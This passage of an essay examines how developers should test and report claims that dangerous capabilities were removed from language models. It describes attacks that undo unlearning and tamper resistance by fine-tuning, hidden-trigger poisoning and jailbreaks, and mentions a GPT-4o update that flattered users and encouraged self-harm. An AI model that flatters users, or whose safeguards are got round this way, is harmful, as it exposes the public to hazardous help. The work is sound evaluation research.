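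Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. The bank could fine-tune the model, but they show that a signature backdoor can survive this. It could add random noise to each application, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. The company could also prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, though this would take far more computation than the training itself. For capability removal, the last remedy seems the most promising, because an auditor who could verify which documents went into training wouldn't need to look for their influence in the weights.

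### What remains useful without a proof

Even without a proof, a developer can state what its claim covers as precisely as a formal guarantee does. A certificate applies to a particular forget set, and MoME's guarantee applies to the core but not the branch. A developer can likewise identify the documents it left out or the tasks it tested, and the exact weights file the result applies to.

Making a result independent of the attack is much harder. Filtering achieves this for individual documents, because no attack can extract the influence of a document that never entered training. For capabilities, developers have to rely on tests. The results depend less on any one attack if the tests include many attacks, some of them unknown to the developer.

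Passing a particular test doesn't prove that a model's capability has been removed. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) presents a score meant to help companies show users that their data has been deleted. The score compares how probable the original and unlearned models find a piece of text, and the gap should be large only for deleted text. Where the gap was too small, the researchers trained the unlearned model to widen it. Then they had the original model write the answers, and rejected any draft with too large a gap. This greatly improved the results, but the service still runs the original weights, which contain the deleted data's influence, so anyone who stole them would recover everything.

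Formal guarantees also account for repeated releases. Under differential privacy, the ε values of successive releases add up. For a series of deletion requests, *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold after every request, not just the last. Capability scores don't add up in a comparable way, but a developer can list every version it has released and consider what an attacker could do with several of them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. With open weights, an attacker may not even need to compare versions, because anyone who has already downloaded a version with the capability can keep using it after the developer removes the capability from the next version.

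## How should the adversary be chosen?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model lacks a capability, so developers have to test it against particular attackers, and someone has to choose them. Cryptographers assume the strongest attacker they can define. The UK's privacy regulator assumes a determined but fairly ordinary person. Some AI researchers ask only whether an attack would take more resources than getting the capability another way.

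### Assuming the worst

Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "open design" in a 1975 paper reprinted in the course slides *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017). Protection should depend on keys, which are easy to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and nobody can keep a widely distributed system secret.

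Modern cryptography turns the principle into a game with exact rules. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, a referee encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to say which. A guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

advantage = |Pr[correct answer] − 1/2|.

An encryption scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power can gain more than a negligible advantage. This definition limits what attackers may see and how much computing power they may use, but not their methods, so a proof of security also covers methods nobody has invented yet.

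A similar game could test capability-removal claims. A referee gives the attacker the unlearned model, a full description of the unlearning method and a fixed budget. After the attack, the referee tests the model on questions the attacker hasn't seen. The referee repeats the process with a reference model that never had the capability, and the attacker's advantage is the difference between the two scores. Without a proof, the referee can only measure the advantage of attackers who take part, and a better attacker might have a larger one.

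A major advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict who will attack. It therefore suits published weights, which anyone may attack, and harms so serious that even one successful attack would be unacceptable. Qi and colleagues distinguish it from asking whether an average user will accidentally remove a safeguard, which is a much easier test to pass.

The main objection is that an attacker with unlimited resources always succeeds, because enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. Someone has to set a limit, and cryptographers disagree about limits too. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, describes an attacker by a type of machine, such as an ordinary computer or a quantum computer with limited running time, and a price for each resource the machine uses. It finds that standard security categories can rank differently when these assumptions change.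 It admits only assumptions that someone has defended in a peer-reviewed publication, a standard or an estimation tool, to keep out convenient ones. Testers of AI models could adopt the same rule immediately.

### The motivated intruder

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, sets a less demanding test for organisations that publish anonymised records. They must consider a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will make enquiries, for instance by advertising for information. The intruder might be a journalist, an estranged partner, a stalker or a researcher trying to expose a weakness. For valuable data, such as financial records, the organisation should also consider people with specialist tools and people willing to commit crimes.

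The law requires protection against the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology, not against every theoretical possibility. In an example from the ICO, a public authority answers a researcher's yearly request for statistics about a program for three years. It refuses in the fourth because the program has fewer participants, a well-known event has given people a motive to identify them, and the press has published more about them.

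This approach works best when each successful attack does limited harm and the data are useful to many people. An organisation can also run the test in practice by hiring someone to act as the intruder.

The weakness of the motivated intruder test is that its result depends on which intruder the tester imagines. A stalker with access to a library wouldn't have solved the equations behind the 2010 census tables, but a researcher trying to expose a weakness would have, and the ICO lists both as possible intruders. Ordinary intruders are also becoming more capable, and the ICO now counts AI chatbots among their likely sources of information.

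Testing against a typical intruder works less well for dangerous capabilities. Suppose 1,000 people try to get a model to help them with a biological weapon, and one of them is a trained virologist who knows how to fine-tune the model. The test gives the right answer for the other 999 but misses the person most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### The attacker who counts the cost

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed making a published model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch." This goal doesn't require stopping every attacker. The developer simulates the attacker's fine-tuning while training the model. In a small experiment, this method largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender but still let it learn to classify their professions.

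Generalized beyond training from scratch, the condition is

cost of recovery > cost of the cheapest alternative,

where the alternative might be another company's model, a hired expert or stolen weights. Henderson and colleagues counted the cost of both data and computation. The condition gives testers a natural place to stop, since an attacker gains nothing by spending more on recovery than the alternative costs. It also matches the view of Casper and colleagues that defenses against tampering can only hope to make it sufficiently onerous.

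People have different alternatives to a withheld model. A state agency may be able to steal a comparable one, while an amateur may have no other route. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by assuming that members of each group find adequate substitutes at a constant rate λ. If the developer withholds its model, the share of the group that still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). An immediate release would have given that same share something new.

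Commey's baseline sets λ, the annual rate of finding a substitute for the model, at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, such as maintainers of open software. After one year, 39 percent of these adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding the model delays a larger share of defenders. But opportunistic attackers with no other route would all still lack one. The rates are illustrative, and Commey stresses that the result doesn't by itself favor release.

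If one skilled team restores a capability and uploads the resulting model, everyone else only has to download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. For published weights, then, the relevant measure is how much effort the most capable attacker willing to share the result would need, even if the developer is mainly worried about amateurs.

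These approaches can be combined. It makes sense to assume the worst about what attackers know of the defense, because secrets leak and the assumption adds little to the tester's work. The intruder test is better for identifying motives and outside information, and the cost comparison helps set a budget.

### Rules for settling the details

A developer should start from the access that the release grants. The ICO requires this for data, because a public file is exposed to everyone, while a file shared under contract is exposed mainly to its recipients. Shankar and colleagues make the same point about unlearning, and report that most published evaluations assume only query access, which understates the threat in most real deployments. Starting from the access granted also keeps a developer from rejecting a method for a query-only model because it fails against fine-tuning.

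Access can also widen after the release. The ICO tells organisations to consider hackers and rogue employees, and Henderson and colleagues cite Meta's Llama, whose weights leaked online after Meta gave them only to approved applicants. Following the ICO's advice literally would mean treating every hosted model as open-weight, since its weights could be stolen. No source solves this problem, but a developer could report one result for the access it grants and another for stolen weights, and let readers judge how likely a theft is. A later fine-tuning service is easier to handle because the developer decides when to open it and can promise to retest the model first. The ICO asks for a similar review before an organisation gives data to new recipients.

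A developer can't recall model weights after publishing them, so a test of published weights should allow for attackers several years from now. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

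None of these sources specifies how large the allowance should be. If the price of an attack halved every year, $10,000 would buy in five years what costs $320,000 today, so a tester could multiply the budget by 32. Attackers also need less skill than they used to. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. But no multiplier covers a new kind of attack, so even a generous test of published weights can go out of date.

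The adversary should be assumed to combine related releases. In the census, tables that looked harmless separately revealed records when combined. The ICO describes a similar case from 2006, when Netflix published movie ratings from 500,000 subscribers and researchers identified some of them using a public movie website. It is a fairly safe inference that related releases for a model include other companies' models as well as the developer's own earlier versions. An attacker might take virology facts from one model and ask a second, which has lost those facts, to plan an experiment around them. Nobody can test every combination, but a developer can let testers use the best available open-weight model alongside the one being tested.

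Testers should adapt their attacks to the defense, as Qi and colleagues insist. Their work on TAR shows why. They plotted the model's error during fine-tuning and saw it jump in the first few steps, because the updates were so large that they damaged the model. So they started with smaller updates, increased their size over the first 100 steps, and then gradually reduced it. This attack consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. A tester who had run only the standard attacks could have concluded that TAR had removed the knowledge, when it had mainly made training unstable.

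Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that some people agree security shouldn't depend on secrecy but would still keep the design secret, because attackers then have to work harder and risk detection. This argument is reasonable for a hosted model, where an attacker who has to experiment sends more suspicious prompts and may lose the account. It is much weaker for published weights, because an attacker can experiment unnoticed for months on a private computer.

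Developers should set the adversary's budget before they see the results. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state their requirements, ideally including the attackers they have in mind, before gathering evidence. Otherwise, a developer whose safeguard fails after 600 steps of fine-tuning can choose a budget of 500 afterwards and truthfully report that the safeguard withstood it. Qi and colleagues compare a stated budget to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

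The definition of a successful attack also needs to be set in advance. When Hossain and colleagues let attacks reduce a model's general ability by up to 20 percent, instead of their usual 10, the attacks produced more harmful models, with especially large increases for two small Qwen models.

If the budget is fixed at fifteen minutes, manufacturers may build safes that open soon after that. Testers can reduce this problem by continuing past the limit until the defense fails.

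### Restricting access instead

If an agency or developer can't protect a release against the whole public, it can give fewer people access. The US government runs secure research data centers where approved researchers analyze confidential census records. The researchers swear a lifelong oath, face prison if they break it, and may take out only results that officials have reviewed. The ICO notes that such controls can let an organisation include more detail and still protect people.

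AI companies have begun to do something similar. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks than the general models, which refuse most cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialized biology model for organizations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. OpenAI opened the model to selected US customers in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

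Programs that vet users leave the capability in the model. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, with more safeguards on Fable. Anyone who stole those weights would have the full capability. A company that relies on vetting should therefore test it against people who lie on their applications, steal an approved user's account or work for an approved organization. It also has less control than a research data center, because its staff can't read every answer before a customer sees it.

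Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access helps little once an equally capable open model exists. Restricting access can also exclude useful people, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software but has no institution to vouch for them.

One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Commey shows that this gives them a real head start only if they finish deploying their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, the probability of success with a window of τ years is

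[μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and λ is 0.95, as before. A six-month window then works 52 percent of the time, and a one-year window 64 percent. No window, however long, works more than 68 percent of the time, because some adversaries will find a substitute first.

### Three releases worked through

Suppose a developer has used unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model and can release the model in three ways. The assumptions below follow from the rules above, and the dollar amounts and service limits are invented for illustration.

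| | Queries only | Queries and fine-tuning | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts and replies, with a separate test for stolen weights | The same, plus private copies trained on the customer's data | Everything, permanently, including earlier published versions |
| Budget | $10,000, or about 167,000 exchanges | 30,000 training examples | Up to the cost of the cheapest alternative |
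| Outside knowledge | The unlearning method, public papers, other open models | The same, plus experience of what the provider's checks let through | The same papers and models, plus any attack that someone has shared |

A determined individual might spend $10,000 attacking the query-only service. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. At those prices, an exchange with 1,000 tokens each way costs six cents, so $10,000 buys about 167,000 exchanges. A tester who tries 2,000 prompts makes little more than one percent as many attempts. Account bans reduce the attacker's number, but an attacker can open new accounts and practice on an open-weight model first. The attacker can also paste biology papers into the prompt, so some test questions should come with the relevant paper. Because biology is a high-stakes subject, the ICO's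 advice on valuable data suggests testing a better-funded attacker as well.

For the fine-tuning service, the attacker's budget depends on the developer's own limits. If the service accepts 10,000 examples per training job and lets a customer retrain the resulting copy twice, the attacker can use 30,000 examples. Che and colleagues needed at most 128 to reverse most of the unlearning methods they tested, so a realistic limit on the number of examples offers almost no protection, and the defense depends nearly entirely on the provider's checks.

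The main test should therefore leave those checks on and let attackers resubmit data until some gets through. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that mix a small share of harmful examples into ordinary ones, or that train the model to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. If the provider reruns unlearning on each customer's copy, testers should attack the copy the customer receives. A second test with the checks off would show what happens when they fail.

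For published weights, comparing the cost of an attack with the cost of training from scratch gives a much larger budget than researchers usually allow. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 34 hours of chip time, while training one of their models took about 15,600. An attacker who stops only when training from scratch would take less chip time could therefore use more than 450 times as much as they did. Cheaper chips don't change this ratio, because they lower both costs, so the 32-fold allowance applies only to budgets in dollars.

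If another open-weight model already has the capability, the budget shrinks to almost nothing, because the cheapest alternative is to download that model for free. The test then measures only added risk, and a developer could pass it without having removed anything.

### What caution costs, and who should decide

Many developers will object that defending against strong adversaries makes models less useful, and TAR's damage to general ability supports this objection. Hosted models have a milder version of the problem. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Engadget reported that its deliberately cautious safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and passed those prompts to a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms,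 while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. If one biology user in 10,000 is malicious and the safeguards wrongly stop 5 percent of the others, they stop about 500 harmless users for every malicious user among them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the malicious user could do.

But assuming a strong attacker in a test makes the model worse only if the developer keeps strengthening the removal until the model passes. The developer could instead restrict access, or claim protection only against weaker attackers. The objection is much stronger when a law or company policy forbids release until the model passes, because the choice of attacker then determines how much usefulness everyone gives up.

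A developer's incentives can lead it to choose the wrong adversary. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximizing its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that it pays for. If χ is 0.1 and a release earns $50 million but does $200 million of harm, the laboratory pays $20 million and keeps $30 million. The laboratory can also be too cautious, because it doesn't receive all the benefits to its users. In a catastrophe, however, the damages could far exceed what a company could pay, so χ would be very small.

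Governments don't always choose the adversary well either. In 2026 the United States imposed export controls after someone found a jailbreak technique. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned by July and that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known attack. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded independently, someone who made 100 attempts without losing the account would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a new technique might do better. The Commerce Department banned noise in the census without saying which attackers the permitted methods must withstand.

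A better arrangement would be for a public body to define the adversary and set the threshold for success, for developers to choose how to meet that standard, and for outsiders to run the attacks. The AI Security Institute already recommends using third parties to gather or assess the evidence. The ICO suggests that organisations consult representatives of the people in the data, such as trade unions and patient groups. For hazardous biology, the equivalent would be to consult public health agencies and the biologists whose legitimate work the safeguards block.

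## What should a capability-removal claim state?

After choosing an adversary and running the tests, a developer still has to report what it found, and most developers publish very little. Casper and colleagues read the technical report or model card (the document published alongside a model) for the most popular 2025 release from each of the ten organizations whose language models people download most. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, usually in a paragraph or less, and some of those passages were about later safety training instead of the original data. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported fine-tuning its own model maliciously before release. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators, most known for their use in deepfakes, and found only brief mentions of data selection for two of them.

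They caution that a developer may have done work it didn't report. But a reader can't tell whether a test was never run or just not reported, so the lack of a reported test is a poor basis for trusting a model.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, is another example besides OpenAI. In July 2026 it explained how it had decided to publish the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests.

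### What current claims leave out

In a press release about the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, the University of Oxford (2025) said that filtering had left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities," however much anyone tried to train it afterward. The release gives the attack budget, 10,000 steps and more than 300 million tokens, but the quoted sentence omits that limit. Published papers give an attacker with a larger budget a basis for teaching the model. The sentence also omits attacks that supply the missing information in the prompt, which the researchers had shown to work. Casper and O'Brien, who worked on the filtering study, later wrote with colleagues that an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

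Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the versions trained to comply "did not provide new uplift" on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. This is a claim about added risk, not removal. The post properly states its baseline, existing open-weight models, though it doesn't name those models or give any scores, margins of error, training data or number of training steps. It describes the study as eliciting worst-case capabilities, but the only training it mentions taught the models to stop refusing. OpenAI had run a harsher test on gpt-oss by also training it to get better at biology and hacking.

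Researchers who propose defenses are often more explicit. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a way to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. The developer releases most of the weights but protects a small, safety-critical part, for instance by freezing or encrypting it. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain that part, on the grounds that this is "substantially more expensive than ordinary downstream fine-tuning," but it doesn't quantify the difference. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker controls the training data, the training objective, and the size and number of updates. Success against the first attacker is weak evidence of success against the second, even if both papers describe their defenses as resisting malicious fine-tuning.

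### Lessons from privacy reporting

Buyers of privacy software have had a similar problem. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its differential privacy software will make it impossible to reidentify anyone in a database. The agency wrote guidelines to help people work out what such promises mean.

Near and Darais (2023), in the draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, arranged the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. The privacy-loss budget ε is at the top, followed by the unit of privacy (whose data, or how much data, the guarantee protects) and then the correctness and security of the software. The bottom covers whom the system trusts, who can access the raw data, and how the organization collected it. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so a leak of the raw data makes even an excellent ε worthless. The final version, by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz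 (2025), keeps the pyramid.

Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important in many ways than ε. They imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 610 lattes or 611, but an attacker might still learn that the number was in the hundreds. If the unit is a customer, the guarantee covers all of that customer's purchases. Two systems can therefore have the same ε but protect very different things. The equivalent question for a capability is whether the developer removed certain facts, a whole subject or the ability to complete a task.

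A single number can mislead even when its unit is clear. Near and Darais show that, under one common variant of differential privacy, a developer can truthfully report ε = 1.45 or ε = 4.39 for the same system, depending on the choice of δ. They recommend publishing the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion.

Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a guest post on Desfontaines's blog, goes further and recommends reporting the whole curve of error rates an attacker can achieve, or a single number if it summarizes the curve closely. An attacker who guesses whether someone's record is in a dataset can miss people who are there or wrongly flag people who aren't. If we know only that a system has ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker could keep both error rates as low as about 12 percent. If we also know that the system uses bell-curve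 noise, the best attacker with equal error rates is wrong about 40 percent of the time.

Removal claims need a curve too, showing how much of the lost capability an attack recovers as its budget grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack recovers 5 percent of one model's lost capability after 100 steps and 90 percent after 10,000, while for another model it recovers 20 percent after 100 steps and 30 percent after 10,000. A developer could make either model look better by choosing when to stop the attack. Kulynych can often replace the privacy curve with one number, μ, because the shape of the curve is known. Nobody has shown that relearning curves have a standard shape, so a developer should report results at several budgets.

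Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, designed a standard card for describing uses of differential privacy and filled it in for 21 uses. The card lists any figures published without protection and whether the organization plans to use the same data again. An organization can choose among three levels of detail, and only the most detailed requires it to describe the adversaries it considered. This makes sense for differential privacy, whose guarantee doesn't depend on what an attacker knows. A capability-removal claim has no such guarantee, so even the shortest version of the claim should describe the adversary.

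### Eight things to state

The claim should first state exactly which model it covers. A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer should also say whether the tests used compressed weights and which optional parts were switched on. Chen and colleagues' guarantee, for example, holds only while their model's added branch is off. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes recording whether developers repeated their safety tests after changes such as preference tuning (further training on people's choices between answers) or distillation (training one model to copy another).

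The developer should name a specific capability, since "biology" is too broad, and explain how it measured that capability. A score means little without the number and format of the questions and the rule for marking answers. The same paper's proposed card also includes whether people, another AI model or both did the grading, and which model. The developer should also state the threshold for success and confirm that it set this before testing.

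The developer then has to list which kinds of access the claim covers and which it excludes. People who read only that a capability is gone will probably assume it is gone for everyone. Naming the exclusions, as *Gradient Immunity* does, prevents that misunderstanding and takes almost no effort.

A claim should state the attack budget in more than one unit. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, computation or effort, and a defense that seems strong when measured in steps can cost little money to defeat. The claim should also state what outside knowledge the attacker can give the model, such as papers or access to a search engine. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, a developer shouldn't assume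 that a model without biology knowledge is also bad at looking it up.

The statement should also identify the reference model and give its scores after the same attack. If the developer has no reference model, it should say so and claim only that certain attacks failed. If it compared its model with rival models instead, it should claim low added risk and avoid the word "removed".

Results need margins of error and separate figures for the most dangerous topics. In their work on matching images, Chen and colleagues tested their own audit by deliberately leaving 14 of 676 people in the training data of a model that was supposed to have forgotten all 676. When they ranked people by how well the model seemed to remember them, all 14 came in the top 15. The average over everyone didn't reveal the problem until they left in about 5 percent of the people.

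A capability-removal claim should list the attacks used, including those that failed, and state how many settings the testers tried and who the testers were. It should say whether the people who built the defense knew the attacks in advance. It should also say whether outsiders were free to publish what they found, since Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing.

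Finally, the claim should give a date and list the events that would void it. Near and Darais warn of an equivalent event in privacy, a leak of raw data. For a tested removal claim, the list should also include the discovery of a successful new attack.

### A vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a company announces: "We have removed dangerous virology knowledge from Heron-8B." The model, the company's tests and every figure below are invented.

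| Item | Full statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron-8B version 2, the uncompressed file with the published fingerprint |
| Capability and measure | Answering 1,200 unpublished questions on making and enhancing dangerous viruses, of which 200 are about fixing failed laboratory procedures. The model writes its own answers and two virologists grade them. The company set the limit in advance: no topic may score more than 5 points above the attacked reference |
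| Access | Queries through the public service. Not covered: fine-tuning, stolen or published weights, web search, or scientific papers pasted into the prompt |
| Budget and knowledge | Three teams, each with four weeks, $10,000 of queries, a virologist and an engineer. They know the unlearning method and can practice on any open-weight model |
| Reference model | A model of the same size and design, trained without virology documents and attacked by the same teams with the same budget |
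| Result, all questions | Original model 62%, attacked model 24%, attacked reference 21%. The gap of 3 points has a margin of error of 3 |
| Result, laboratory procedures | Original model 55%, attacked model 33%, attacked reference 20%. The gap of 13 points has a margin of error of 9 |
| Attacks and testers | Five kinds of prompt attack, including long conversations written by hand. Two teams came from outside the company, chose their own attacks and may publish their results |
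| Date and limits | Testing ended on October 10, 2026. The claim lapses after a year, or earlier if the company changes the model, offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights, if the weights leak, or if anyone demonstrates an attack that exceeds the limit |

The full statement contradicts the announcement. Across all the questions, the attacks recovered about 7 percent of the gap between the original and reference models, which could be chance. On questions about laboratory procedures, they recovered 37 percent, and the score exceeded the company's own limit. The margins of error account only for which questions the testers happened to ask, not for attacks that none of the three teams thought of.

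Excluding pasted papers is serious because anyone can paste in a paper. The company may have had a good reason to test memory separately, but nothing in the original announcement indicated that it had done so.

Few people will read a table like this, so the company also needs a short version. It could write: "In tests ending in October 2026, people with $10,000 to spend on queries got little more information about dangerous virology from Heron-8B than from a model never trained on it, except on laboratory procedures. We did not test fine-tuning, published weights or prompts containing scientific papers." This is longer than the announcement but fits in a press release.

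Now suppose the company publishes the weights in December. The fingerprint, questions and October scores are unchanged, but the claim no longer applies because it never covered people who hold the weights. They can fine-tune the model, and they no longer pay the company for each query, so the $10,000 budget doesn't describe what they can do.

The company would have to test again with a stronger attack. Suppose fine-tuning on virology papers raises Heron-8B's score to 57 percent and the reference's to 34. The attack has then recovered (57 − 34) / (62 − 34), or 82 percent, of the gap. The company can't reuse the reference's old score of 21, because the papers taught the reference something too.

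If the company had only updated a model on its own servers, it could have repeated the October tests and restored the claim. Taking the weights down wouldn't restore it, because other people would already have copies.

### Does a detailed statement help attackers?

A developer might object that this much detail tells attackers where to start. The Heron-8B statement reveals that laboratory procedures are the weak point and that nobody tested fine-tuning. A list of successful attacks could save an attacker weeks of work.

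Like the case for keeping a defense's design secret, the objection is much weaker for published weights than for a hosted model. Fine-tuning is also too well known for anyone to learn of it from a model card. The statement most helps those who can't run the tests themselves, such as a hospital deciding whether to use the model or an official deciding whether to restrict it.

Even for a hosted model, most of the eight items, including the budget, the reference model, the date and the number of questions, would help an attacker very little. The dangerous details are the prompts that worked, the test questions and perhaps the names of the weakest topics. A developer could give those to an outside auditor and publish only the number of successful attacks and the worst score on any topic. It should still publish the worst score because an average could hide it.

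A developer could organize the claim using Nanayakkara and colleagues' levels of detail, with a short statement for the public and a fuller one for auditors. The developer could also publish a fingerprint of the fuller statement so auditors can later confirm that nobody has changed it.

Cryptography may eventually let a developer prove its results while keeping more secret. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular private model got a certain score on a specified test, without revealing the weights or training data. This would help outsiders who suspect that the developer tested one model and released another. It wouldn't prove that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and for large biological models it still takes a great deal of computation. Casper and colleagues describe similar proofs that a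 developer left certain data out of training, which would directly support a filtering claim, but they consider these impractical for training runs with trillions of pieces of data.

Developers may also avoid detail because candor can make them look bad. Nanayakkara and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work with differential privacy and found enthusiasm for a public registry, but also concern about the effort and risk of making their choices public. The Census Bureau has already had this problem. Desfontaines writes that its 2020 method made the data less accurate and the errors much easier to see, which angered many users. The errors from swapping had been easier to ignore.

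A developer that publishes the Heron-8B table would likewise look worse than a competitor that only announces it has removed the knowledge. A shared format would reduce this disadvantage, because a blank entry would be as visible as a bad score. Agreeing on a format takes time, even in differential privacy, where everyone starts from the same mathematical definition. NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) invited comments on a public registry until December 2025. According to OpenDP's *References and resources*, the group behind the proposal was still revising it in March 2026.
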